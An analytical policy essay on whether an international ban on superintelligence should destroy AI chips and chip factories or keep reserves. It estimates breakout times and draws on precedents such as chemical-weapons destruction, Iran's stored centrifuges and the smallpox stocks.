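The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their declared stocks. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). By then the convention's inspectorate, the OPCW, had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes worldwide.

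American costs rose even faster than the delays. In 1985 the US Army expected to spend $1.7 billion and finish in 1994. GAO's *Chemical Weapons Disposal* later put the estimate at $11.9 billion. By then the army had spent about $2 billion, built two of nine planned incinerators and destroyed 2 per cent of the stock. In 2001 the Defense Department raised the estimate to $24 billion, according to a later GAO report, *Chemical Weapons*.

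The main difficulty in destroying chemical weapons was getting permission. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990) blamed the army's problems on strict environmental rules, slow permits, budget cuts, breakdowns and strong opposition from residents in some states. Federal law also stopped the army from moving the weapons to another state, so it had to build a plant at each site. Many residents feared the smoke from incinerators. At Blue Grass in Kentucky, campaigners persuaded the army to neutralise the chemicals instead, but the change took years. GAO's *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997) found that cost and schedule depended largely on whether states and communities accepted the method. The plants were less of a constraint. According to GAO's *Chemical Demilitarization* (2007), officials destroyed weapons considerably faster than forecast after they extended the schedule in 2005.

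Few of these causes would delay chip destruction for long. Accelerators don't poison people nearby, lorries can take them to any suitable site, and many recyclers already have permits to shred electronics. New sites would still need permits, because the dust can contain toxic metals, and residents might object to the noise. Budget cuts could delay any programme. Lawsuits are the more serious risk, since private companies own most of the chips and would challenge both the order to destroy them and the price paid for them.

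Chip owners would also be more reluctant than the army, which was destroying weapons that were already obsolete, because they would lose income with every module shredded. Some governments might share their reluctance and find technical reasons to go slowly. The Chemical Weapons Convention set interim targets, starting with 1 per cent of a country's most dangerous stocks after three years and 20 per cent after five, so other members could see early on who was falling behind. An agreement on chips could set similar targets over months, measured in H100e rather than numbers of chips so that an owner couldn't meet the first few by shredding old V100s.

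## What destruction adds to breakout time

Shredding the world's AI chips would cost their owners hundreds of billions of dollars and end most of the lawful work the chips do. The main benefit would be a longer breakout time, which is the time a state would need to complete the forbidden system after deciding to break the ban. Other states could use that time to notice and intervene.

### Calculating breakout time

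Breakout time has up to four parts:

breakout time = gaining control of chips + preparing the run + computing + rebuilding chip production

Gaining control of the chips might mean sending soldiers into a data centre and expelling the inspectors. Engineers prepare the training run by reconnecting the chips, collecting data and testing their code. Breakout time also includes the time needed to make new chips, which is zero if enough working ones exist.

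Suppose a government seizes one million H100e that are still networked. At 8-bit precision and half their top speed, they would perform about 10^21 operations per second and complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about six days. At 16-bit precision, they would need twelve days.

That computation is roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025. It isn't an estimate of what superintelligence would take. The same chips would need 1.6 years if superintelligence took a hundred times as much computation, and less than an hour and a half if it took a hundredth as much. Engineers would also have to work out how to build such a system, and that research could take longer than all the other steps together.

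A state with no chips and no way to buy any would first have to build a supply chain, which Scher and colleagues think might take a decade or more. The table compares the two cases with two intermediate ones, for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on one million H100e. The estimates are based on two weeks for takeover and preparation, four more weeks to replace missing switches, and three to six months to install new chips.

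| What the state starts with | Rough breakout time |
|---|---|
| One million networked H100e | 3 weeks |
| The same chips without their network switches | 7 weeks |
| No chips, but factories working at the late-2026 rate | 4 to 7 months |
| No chips and no factories | a decade or more |

Destroying most of the chips would hardly change the first row. If a ban left 5 million of the world's 50 million H100e, a government could still seize one million. The computing alone would take a month only if the government could get no more than about 195,000 H100e, and a year only if it could get no more than about 16,000, or 0.03 per cent of the stock. Destruction therefore has to be almost complete before it adds much warning, unless superintelligence takes far more computation than the runs of 2025.

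### Krueger's proposal

David Krueger argued in 2026 for destroying advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Progress in AI depends on enormous spending on hardware, so he thinks this would let governments avoid choosing between spying on everyone to control AI and leaving it uncontrolled for terrorists to use to make biological weapons.

He argues that closing the factories would be easy for governments that wanted to, because so few companies matter. TSMC's know-how is spread across its staff, so no single employee could pass it on, and he thinks this is why Chinese industrial espionage has failed to copy it. Samsung and Intel may be a few years behind TSMC, and China's SMIC is further back. TSMC relies on machines from ASML, which relies on optics from the German company Zeiss. All the leading suppliers are in countries friendly to the United States. He adds that most of the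 chips are in data centres that are hard to hide.

Krueger wants countries to make a serious international commitment and check one another's compliance. He thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to bring in the rest, and sees the United States as the main obstacle because it is ahead and racing hardest. He accepts that governments might have to remove older hardware too. He thinks consumers would lose little except AI if a decade of progress in AI hardware were undone, since phones and laptops have barely improved in that time. He leaves open whether TSMC, which also makes phone chips, would close entirely.

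He also claims that dismantling the hardware would need less surveillance than leaving it in place. Governments might have to watch former industry workers in case they started again in secret, but not the whole population. If the chips remain, he fears that dangerous AI might gradually become cheaper and that governments would tighten their monitoring until it amounted to mass surveillance. Alternatively, a sudden disaster might panic them into bombing data centres, at the risk of a world war. To show that this second fear is no longer fringe, he cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for dominance in AI.

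### The premises

The case for destruction rests on five premises:

1. A dangerous system needs specialised chips in large numbers.
2. A state that keeps such chips could finish before others stopped it.
3. A state without chips or factories would need many years to replace them, and others would notice.
4. Other states would use those years to intervene.
5. The extra warning is worth more than the chips' lawful work.

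**The need for specialised chips.** Destroying accelerators would achieve little if developers could train superintelligence on ordinary computers. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander can barely imagine China enlisting 5 to 10 per cent of the world's computers for a forbidden project, and thinks it couldn't do so secretly. Plan A, the proposed American–Chinese agreement, would respond to a doubling of consumer hardware production with tradable production quotas, redesigned chips or both. Training superintelligence with today's methods therefore seems to require specialised chips. Scher and colleagues warn that a different approach to AI might need far less computation, in which case neither destroying nor monitoring accelerators would stop it.

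The three-week estimate suggests that a government could finish before others can act, but it assumes that a training run about the size of those in 2025 is enough. A government that needed a hundred times as much computation would have to defend its data centres for more than a year and a half.

*If Anyone Builds It* estimates that copying the chip supply chain would take even a technologically advanced country over a decade. One of ASML's most advanced machines weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Other states would have a good chance of noticing a new factory. Barnett and colleagues say that satellite images and electricity monitoring can confirm that a chip factory has shut. The same methods could help show that one has reopened.

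The decade could shrink to a few years if older factories survived. TSMC made Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, without ASML's most advanced machines. About eight million V100s are as fast as one million H100s. If each wafer yielded 40 good chips, a factory processing 50,000 wafers a month could make that many V100s in four months. The state would also need high-bandwidth memory and about 2.4 GW of power for the chips alone, so it could hardly hide the project. But it wouldn't have to recreate all of today's industry. Krueger's willingness to undo a decade of progress is therefore important to his proposal, because closing only the newest factories would give much less warning.

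**What others would do with the warning.** Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats warning as a response window, the time in which a discovery is still early enough to be useful. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret project at a steady average rate of *m* times a month, and the window lasts *w* months. Their chance of missing the project until it is too late is

*e*^(−*mw*)

To keep that chance at 1 per cent, they have to discover such projects within *w*/4.6 months on average. If breakout takes three weeks and other states need two weeks to respond, the window is one week and discovery must take no more than a day and a half on average. If breakout takes ten years and the response takes one year, discovery can take almost two years on average.

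The added breakout time is the best support for Krueger's claim about surveillance, because inspectors who have years to catch a violation don't need to watch every building continuously. Destruction would also end the need to check what people run on the chips. But an authority would still have to search for hidden chips, because it can't shred chips it hasn't found. *Introducing Plan A* describes a system in which each side could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips were at audited sites. If a search missed 1.5 per cent of the world's 50 million H100e, 750,000 H100e would be neither audited nor destroyed.

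Governments may not respond to cheating even if they discover it early. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts that a government would destroy its rival's data centres under Plan A, even if it had caught the rival cheating. The government would lose its own data centres in return, the economic damage would be certain, and a new president might not share the fears that led to the agreement. The paper also warns that even a few days of deliberation could be fatal. A ten-year breakout would give governments time to try sanctions and negotiation first, though they could also waste that time.

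**The value of the lawful work.** This is the main point on which Scher and colleagues disagree with the case for destruction.

### Why Scher and colleagues would keep the chips

Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips would lengthen breakout time. But they think authorities can track chips and verify what people do with them, so the longer warning does not clearly justify shutting off every AI chip. They admit their compromise between safety and political viability may not be the best one.

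The draft would also limit breakout by controlling chip production and sales of chipmaking equipment. Its Executive Council could cap annual chip production at a level that would replace ageing chips and allow modest growth for approved uses. Sales of chips between members would normally go ahead, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's unanimous consent. Scher and colleagues explain that chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can supply a country for much longer. They worry especially about a country that joins the agreement, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws.

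The argument about tracking is more convincing for secret violations than for open ones. An inspector who knows the location of every chip can report that soldiers have taken over a data centre, but can't slow them down. The outcome then depends on whether other states can stop the chips from running within about three weeks. They may well be able to if the data centre is in a small country, but if it is in the United States or China, the only quick way might be to attack a nuclear power.

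Scher and colleagues therefore make a reasonable bet if the permitted work is valuable and superintelligence needs much more computation than past training runs used. The bet looks worse if one more run on the scale of those in 2025 might be enough.

### Destroying chips while factories run

If governments destroyed all 50 million H100e but chipmakers kept selling 10 million a quarter, the stock would be back to its old size in 15 months. If production kept growing on its recent trend, this would take nine months. On that trend, the stock would be about seven months behind its previous course after one year, just over two months behind after two, and less than a month behind after three.

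A state in a hurry wouldn't wait for the whole stock to be rebuilt. At the late-2026 rate, the world's factories make one million H100e in nine days. Even if production were capped at replacing an annual loss of 9 per cent from a stock of 50 million, they would make one million in under three months. Few governments could seize that output, because most of it comes from Taiwan, but for those that could, destroying the existing chips would add little more than half a year to breakout time.

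*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates how long military strikes on chips and chip factories would delay a state determined to build superintelligence. In its model, destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's existing chips had very little effect, because new chips soon replaced them. Striking the factories instead caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long, provided that the attack came before the defender had most of the chips it needed. When both were struck, the delay shrank more slowly as the attack came later.

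In the model, the defender could recover much of the lost time by giving 90 per cent of its surviving chips to its leading laboratory. This nearly cancelled the effect of a combined attack on chips and factories. No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

These results don't apply directly to an agreed programme, because the model assumes that the defender keeps racing and that AI speeds up its own development. Under an agreement, owners would hand over the chips that bombers might miss, and governments could dismantle suppliers such as ASML that the modelled strikes don't hit. The results are a better guide to a state changing its mind soon after the shredding, while its engineers and some of its equipment were still available.

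Letting the stock of accelerators grow during a halt makes breakout faster even if nobody cheats. In Gan's illustrative model, a country that trails by six months needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Computing capacity doubles every six months during the pause, so after two years of full compliance the same country would need only 5.7 months. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either side gains from cooperating, so the agreement can no longer sustain itself.

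Forethought makes the same objection to Plan A, under which computing capacity would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A's designers estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought concludes that governments would have to destroy the factories as well as the chips if such an agreement broke down. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause could make the world worse off, partly because it might leave more computing capacity behind.

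If the tenfold-to-fivefold ratio also held for reductions, so that each tenfold cut in chips made an intelligence explosion take five times as long, destroying 99 per cent of the chips would stretch a one-year explosion to 25 years. That extrapolation is speculative, and it would hold only if nobody replaced the chips.

### Better algorithms and surviving chips

Better algorithms shorten breakout for anyone who has kept some chips. A hidden site with 10,000 H100e would need 1.6 years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after three years the same site could train an equally capable model in about three weeks. Even if a ban on research slowed improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the site would need only about ten days after ten years.

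Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would cut the hidden site's time from 1.6 years to less than three months, and outsiders might have no warning.

Shredding the declared chips would do nothing about this site directly, but it would help inspectors look for it, because they would no longer have to guard thousands of data centres and could concentrate on unexplained uses of power. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that 10,000 of the most advanced chips inside a mountain would need about one tanker of diesel every day, and that 200,000 would need 20. But with better algorithms, the site would need fewer chips and therefore fewer tankers. Destruction, like monitoring, would therefore lose value without a ban on research.

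### Iran's stored centrifuges

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stored its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. It had about 19,000 of these machines, which spin uranium gas to enrich it. The deal let Iran keep 6,104 installed and use 5,060 of those for enrichment. The other 13,000 or so went into storage at the Natanz site, where the IAEA monitored them. Iran could take them out only to replace broken machines.

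In this case, breakout time meant the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened it from two or three months to at least a year. A simple calculation gives similar figures. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work, and Iran's basic centrifuge does about 0.9 units a year. All 19,000 machines would need about three and a half months, and 5,060 would need about 13.

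The one-year breakout estimate was for the installed centrifuges. Iranian technicians had removed the surplus centrifuges in about two months, and they could presumably have reinstalled many of them within months. The deal also removed most of Iran's enriched uranium, so Iran would have had to repeat enrichment work it had already done.

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year, then exceeded them step by step. In January 2020 it announced it would no longer observe any limit on the number of centrifuges, and in 2021 it stopped giving the IAEA access to recordings from the storage area. It appears to have reinstalled some of the stored machines, including about a thousand of a faster type. In early 2023, a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June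 2025.

Destroying the 13,000 machines in 2016 would have slowed Iran down, but probably not by much. Most of the drop in breakout time to 12 days came from newly built, more advanced centrifuges and from a growing stock of uranium already enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further work to reach weapons grade. Iran had kept the workshops and the know-how to build better machines. For a chip ban, the equivalents are the factories and the research into algorithms. Existing models are like the partly enriched uranium, because a developer can continue training one instead of starting from nothing.

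The deal did require Iran to permanently disable one piece of equipment, the unfinished Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium. Technicians removed the reactor's core and filled its tubes with concrete. In 2019 the head of Iran's nuclear agency said that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes beforehand. A government that shreds its accelerators could likewise hide replacements, and these would be harder to find than reactor tubes because chips are smaller and far more numerous.

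Iran's breakout also took longer to prepare than one with stored chips might. Other governments had years to watch Iran exceed one limit after another. A country with stored accelerators could finish a large training run before diplomats had begun to negotiate.

### What permanence changes

A temporary halt gives governments a reason to keep chips for later. Plan A goes further and adds computing capacity during the halt, because its designers think people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They also want the extra capacity to develop AI that people can understand more easily. A permanent ban leaves no later lawful use for frontier training hardware, so only the permitted workloads can justify keeping the chips.

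The risk also lasts longer. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that some government with enough chips decides to break the ban. The chance that at least one does so is 5 per cent over a five-year halt and 39 per cent over fifty years. If the factories stayed shut, wear would reduce the danger only slowly. At a loss of 9 per cent a year, 50 million H100e would take about 41 years to fall to one million.

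Even a law meant to be permanent can be repealed. The United States left the Iran deal under a new president, less than three years after negotiating it. Destroying the hardware would slow a similar reversal of the ban, because a later government could not quickly replace the chips. Supporters of a ban would see that delay as an advantage, while people who think the ban might prove mistaken would see it as a drawback.

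A permanent ban most strengthens the case for dismantling the chip factories. If they keep replacing worn-out chips, breakout time stays short for as long as the ban lasts, whatever happens to the existing chips. Dismantling the factories, including the older ones that could make a V100, would make it harder each year to gather enough working chips for a large training run, because chips that wore out would not be replaced.

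Whether to shred the existing chips as well depends mainly on which workloads the ban permits. If it permits today's general-purpose models, the chips are worth hundreds of billions of dollars to their owners, and Scher and colleagues have a strong argument for keeping them. If it permits only narrow systems such as medical imaging, most of the chips would sit idle under guard, and society would lose much less by destroying them. Destroying only the idle chips would save money on guarding them but might not lengthen breakout time, since a country that kept more than 16,000 H100e for its hospitals could still repeat a 2025 training run within a year.

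A government that wants to destroy chips also has a reason to start early. Forethought points out that adding computing capacity later is much easier than removing it once people depend on it. Chips would also grow scarcer each year the government waited after closing the factories, giving their owners more to lose and more money to spend on lobbying.

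## Keeping a reserve against states that break the ban

Governments that shred their accelerators can't use them later if another state breaks the ban. Some people therefore think the parties to the ban should keep a reserve. They argue that some state may start building superintelligence in secret, and that countries without chips could not respond in time when they found out.

This argument also assumes that the chips can achieve something sanctions or an air strike can't, and that the benefit exceeds the danger of someone misusing the reserve. Whether these assumptions hold depends on what the parties would do with the chips. They could race the offender to superintelligence, run existing AI models for defence and detection, or deter offenders by threatening to resume development.

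A separate reserve is necessary only if a ban destroys or idles most of the stock. Under the MIRI draft agreement, owners would keep tens of millions of H100e in service, so the United States and China would each have a huge reserve without setting any chips aside.

### Racing the offender

If nobody can control a superintelligence, winning the race to build one is no better than losing it, and a second project only makes disaster more likely. Racing makes more sense if control is difficult but possible, because a careful government might succeed where a reckless one would fail.

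An example with invented figures shows how the choice to race can depend on the other states' own chance of losing control. In it, a loss of control counts as a loss of 1, and domination by an offender that keeps control counts as 0.3. An offender left alone has a 50 per cent chance of losing control, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. If other states race, they win half the time, but the race makes the offender hurry, which raises its chance of losing control to 60 per cent. If the other states have a 20 per cent chance of losing control of their own system, the expected loss falls to 0.46. If haste raises that chance to 70 per cent, the expected loss is 0.71, which is worse than not racing. Racing and not racing have the same expected loss when the other states' chance of losing control is 58 per cent.

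The other states would also start late. The hidden site with 10,000 H100e described earlier would need 1.6 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. If the other states needed two weeks to prepare and used equally good methods, they could overtake it with about 21,000 H100e if they discovered it halfway through, but would need about 365,000 if they discovered it a month before it finished. No reserve would be large enough against a government that openly seized a million networked H100e, because it could finish the same computation in six days, before the others were ready to start.

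A reserve for racing would therefore need engineers, data and tested code as well as chips, and so would amount to a suspended superintelligence project. Keeping it in working order for decades would be hard. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) examines how a disarmed state might stay able to rebuild nuclear weapons, and counts the loss of skills and the slow decay of the programme among the main practical problems. After thirty years of a permanent ban, few working engineers would ever have run a large training job.

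The other states also have to know the secret project exists before they can race it. If they know where it is, they can usually stop it faster by cutting its power or bombing it. A racing reserve is therefore useful only when governments are sure a project exists but can't find it or don't dare attack it, perhaps because it belongs to a nuclear-armed state.

A racing reserve makes no sense for a government that bans superintelligence permanently because it believes nobody could control one. It is more consistent with a temporary halt, whose supporters expect that people will eventually learn how to control a superintelligence.

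### Running existing AI for defence

Inference with existing models is enough to look for a secret project and defend against the AI it produces. Analysts could use the models to search satellite images, electricity records and customs papers for signs of a hidden site. Engineers could use them to find and repair security flaws in power grids and banks before an offender's AI exploited those flaws.

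A fairly small reserve could do a lot of this work. An H100 running a trillion-parameter model at a tenth of the chip's top 8-bit speed produces roughly 100 tokens a second. A thousand H100s would produce about 8.6 billion tokens a day, far more than human analysts could check.

A reserve used to run existing models would help most while the offending state was still building a superintelligence, by improving the chances of stopping it. The models would probably be of little use against a finished superintelligence.

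If a ban lets ordinary data centres run general-purpose models, governments can borrow capacity from them in an emergency and don't need a reserve. If it permits only narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, a defensive reserve would exempt the most capable models from the ban, which are also the most likely to be able to do AI research. The reserve's staff would then need as much supervision as anyone else.

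### Threatening to resume development

Deterrence requires a potential offender to believe that other states would resume development and that it would then lose its advantage. The first belief is hard to create, because a government that considers superintelligence fatal to everyone would be threatening its own population along with the offender's. The offender might well decide that it was bluffing. The threat is more believable from a government that considers the technology dangerous but manageable.

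Nuclear strategists have debated a similar idea since 1946. As Ford recounts, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, recognised that an international authority couldn't defend its plants against the countries that hosted them. It proposed spreading the plants among the major powers, so that if one seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs and none would gain a monopoly. In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell applied the same reasoning to a world without nuclear weapons, in which "factory would deter factory". The political scientist Kenneth Waltz replied that only finished weapons deter. He also worried that an aggressor could seize territory before its victim had rebuilt any weapons, and then dare the victim to start a nuclear war to recover it.

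### Schelling on rearmament

In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that disarmed states keep the ability to rearm, so the stability of a disarmed world depends on how a race to rearm would go.

Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), gives the example of the United States, which in September 1939 had almost none of the munitions it later used in the Second World War. This only delayed its part in the fighting. He warned that differences in how fast countries could rebuild nuclear weapons might decide a war, because the side that expected to finish first would expect to dominate the other. Each side's nuclear facilities would become the other's main target, and commandos or ordinary explosives might be enough to destroy them.

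Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, returned to the subject when abolishing nuclear weapons became a popular idea again. He proposed describing a country's nuclear status by how many weapons it could produce by a given date, rather than by whether it had any. He thought every responsible government would make sure it could get bomb material in a crisis and would assume that others had done the same. The first country to rebuild a few bombs might use them on its rivals' facilities or demand surrender. He concluded that abolition would produce "a nervous world" in which countries kept rearmament plans on high alert and every crisis was a nuclear crisis.

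The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that favours disarmament, accepted in a reply that governments would have rearmament plans but denied that they would feel an irresistible urge to strike first. It argued that they would weigh the consequences, and that the great powers would not have disarmed unless their relations had already improved. The argument about improved relations is weaker for a ban on superintelligence, because rivals might agree to one out of fear while still distrusting each other.

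Schelling's reasoning, which often supports keeping some weapons, also counts against a reserve when applied to chips. If every country has to start without chips or factories, the race takes a decade or more, a lead of a few weeks hardly matters, and other states can see the new factories going up. If each rival has a million H100e in storage, the race takes about three weeks and a lead of a few days could be decisive. So although a reserve makes countries safer against a state that secretly breaks the ban, it would also give each rival a strong reason to start first, or to destroy the others' chips at the first sign of trouble.

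Rivals would also find it hard to tell whether a reserve was a hedge or a preparation to cheat. If the United States kept 100,000 H100e for emergencies, China would see machines that could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in 58 days. China would probably want its own reserve, and would have reason to make it slightly larger or faster to activate.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker in one way, because a country that rebuilds a bomb can expect to control it. If governments came to believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, they would have much less reason to fear losing a race to build one. But the danger Schelling described would remain as long as one government thought it could control one, or suspected that its rival thought so.

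### Sanctions, denial and sabotage

States can also respond to an offender without keeping any accelerators for the purpose. In a post on countries outside its proposed agreement, MIRI describes three kinds of pressure:

- Sanctions, including trade restrictions, visa bans and import bans on the country's AI services.
- Denial of chips and of the machines for making them, so that the country's existing accelerators wear out without replacement.
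- Disruption, starting with cyberattacks and escalating to seizing or disabling hardware and, in extreme cases, destroying it.

These measures work at very different speeds. Sanctions can take years, and a determined government may endure them. MIRI gives North Korea as a precedent for this kind of pressure, but North Korea developed nuclear weapons and still has them. Denial works well against a country with few chips of its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest country would probably need a couple of years to reach today's frontier, so denial would have time to take effect. Denial would do little against a country that already had a million H100e.

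Disruption is the only one of these that could stop a training run within weeks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a balance they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each great power knows that if it tries to dominate the others through AI, they will sabotage its project by secretly degrading its training runs or, if necessary, physically attacking its data centres. They think the great powers are already close to this situation, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

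A threat to sabotage a rival's data centre is more credible than a threat to resume development, because carrying it out doesn't require a state to build something it considers fatal. Sabotage and missile strikes also require no reserve of accelerators. However, states can't attack a site they haven't found, and attacking a nuclear power could start a war. A racing reserve would let states respond without attacking, but the offender could still start a war by attacking the reserve.

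Hendrycks and his co-authors want countries to make their own advanced chips so that a crisis over Taiwan doesn't cut off the supply. They aren't proposing disarmament. Sabotage could be easier under a ban than they assume, because there would be fewer large data centres to watch.

MIRI's post also contains an argument against reserves, although the post doesn't present it that way. A reserve meant to contain one violation could lead to more. If a country breaks the ban and others are unsure they can stop it, those that still have computing hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race. A country without hardware can't join, so it has more reason to make sanctions and sabotage work.

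Under the MIRI agreement, a country that withdraws must spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large clusters. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to cooperate for a year. The clause would still be useful, because a refusal would warn other members and give them legal grounds to act.

### The smallpox stocks

Governments have already had to decide whether to keep a small amount of smallpox virus, which could kill millions, in case somebody else has it. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. In the mid-1970s about 75 laboratories had reported holding the virus, and in 1978 it escaped from one in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or sent them away until the only official stocks were in Atlanta and Moscow. Russia later moved its stock to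 a laboratory near Novosibirsk. WHO inspects both sites every two years, and a WHO committee must approve research with the live virus.

The two stocks were supposed to be temporary. WHO first planned to have them destroyed by the end of 1993, then by June 1995, then by June 1999, and then by the end of 2002. In 2002 its member states allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for research without setting a new date. They discussed it again in 2011 and 2014 and still didn't set a date.

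Supporters of destroying the smallpox stocks, including Donald Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, argued that the virus could leak or fall into the wrong hands. Researchers had already sequenced it, and manufacturers make the vaccine from a different virus. Supporters of keeping the stocks, chiefly the United States and Russia, replied that scientists needed the live virus to test drugs, and that a secret stock might exist somewhere. They had some reason to worry about a secret stock, because a former Soviet official had described a large programme to turn smallpox into a weapon. In 2018 the United States approved tecovirimat, the first drug specifically for smallpox. The approval showed that the research had been useful, but it also removed one reason to continue it.

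On 1 July 2014, a government scientist clearing out a cold-storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found six forgotten vials of smallpox that seemed to date from the 1950s. Neither official inventory had included them, and tests found live virus in two. The discovery didn't settle whether to destroy the official stocks, because both sides could cite it. Those who wanted to keep the stocks could say that other forgotten samples probably existed, so the world still needed research, while their opponents could say that even a careful government had lost track of the virus, so nobody should trust governments to store it safely.

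Four years later, Canadian researchers described how they had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA they ordered by post. If people can rebuild smallpox, destroying the stocks won't remove the danger for good, but keeping them is also less necessary, because researchers could recreate the virus if they needed it. Better algorithms could have a similar effect on a ban, since they let an offender do more with fewer chips.

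The two laboratories kept smallpox to develop drugs and tests, not to answer a smallpox attack with another. The closest equivalent is a chip reserve that runs existing models for defence. The comparison doesn't support any other kind of reserve, including one kept to race a state that breaks the ban.

There is also a stronger case for keeping a reserve of smallpox than of chips. A single vial can start an epidemic because the virus multiplies, whereas six forgotten H100s would need more than five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A secret stock of chips has to be large to be dangerous, so inspectors are more likely to find it than a hidden vial.

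The repeated postponements are the most worrying part of the comparison. Each had a reasonable justification at the time, and the two countries that held the stocks were the ones that most wanted to keep them. According to Ford, the political scientist Harald Müller expected something similar of nuclear programmes kept ready for rebuilding, because the institutions running them would have an interest in preventing their own abolition. An agency running a chip reserve would probably also find new reasons to keep it every few years.

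### Designing a reserve

**Size.** The size of the reserve should depend on its purpose. The table shows what reserves of different sizes could do. It uses the assumptions above for inference and assumes that training runs at half the chips' peak 8-bit speed.

| Reserve | Tokens a day from a trillion-parameter model | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 9 billion | 12 days | 16 years |
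| 10,000 H100e | 86 billion | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 860 billion | 3 hours | 58 days |
| 1 million H100e | 8.6 trillion | 17 minutes | 6 days |

A reserve of 1,000 to 10,000 H100e could do much defensive work, and anyone who seized it would need a long time to complete a training run as large as those of 2025. A racing reserve would need at least 100,000 H100e in many situations, and at that size it would be one of the most dangerous computing sites in the world. Someone could use even the smallest reserve in the table to exceed the treaty's limit within two weeks, so it would need inspectors on site.

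National reserves would be the quickest to use, but they would also frighten rivals the most. A host country could still seize an internationally owned reserve. The Acheson-Lilienthal solution would be to put equal reserves in several countries, so that if one country seized its reserve, the others could seize theirs. With chips, however, those seizures would start the race that the ban is meant to prevent.

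A single site would also be an easy target. Schelling made this objection to proposals for storing nuclear warheads in a few places under international supervision. Inspectors would make the locations known, and an enemy could destroy the warheads in storage or block the roads between them and their missiles. Dividing a defensive reserve of 10,000 H100e among five sites in different countries could avoid this. A host that seized its site would get only 2,000 H100e and would need about eight years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP with them.

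**Joint release.** The parties could require several governments to approve the reserve's release, so that no government could use it alone. If both the United States and China had to agree, either could break the ban and then veto the response. Requiring approval from any three of five governments would avoid this. The next table compares the two rules, assuming that each government independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified request and a 10 per cent chance of approving an unjustified one.

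| Rule | Justified request succeeds | Unjustified request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All five approve | 59% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five approve | 99% | 0.9% |

Governments don't decide independently, so three allies could vote together. China would be very unlikely to accept a panel with three American allies on it, and the United States would object to one with three Chinese allies. They might agree to a panel with one vote for each of them and three for countries that neither dominates, if enough such countries exist.

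The host could ignore a vote, so the reserve also needs a physical safeguard. Technicians could store its network switches in a third country, which would release them only after a vote. A host that seized the chips would then be delayed by several weeks. The switches should not be in a rival's territory, because if the rival were the state breaking the ban, it would refuse to return them.

A defensive reserve doesn't need to be good at training, so the parties could choose chips better suited to inference. Nvidia's H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. Memory usually limits how fast a chip generates text, so 10,000 H20s could serve users about as quickly as 10,000 H100s. But a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take the H20s nearly eight days, compared with 28 hours for the H100s. Well over a million H20s already exist. The reserve's managers could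 also add the slow connections and fixed, fingerprinted models that a ban might require at other inspected sites.

The parties could also give the reserve an end date. Inspectors might shred a fifth of the chips every two years unless four of the five governments voted to keep that share. The remaining stocks of smallpox virus show that a deadline isn't enough when the countries that hold a stock want to keep it, so no country that favoured a permanent reserve should have sole custody of the chips.
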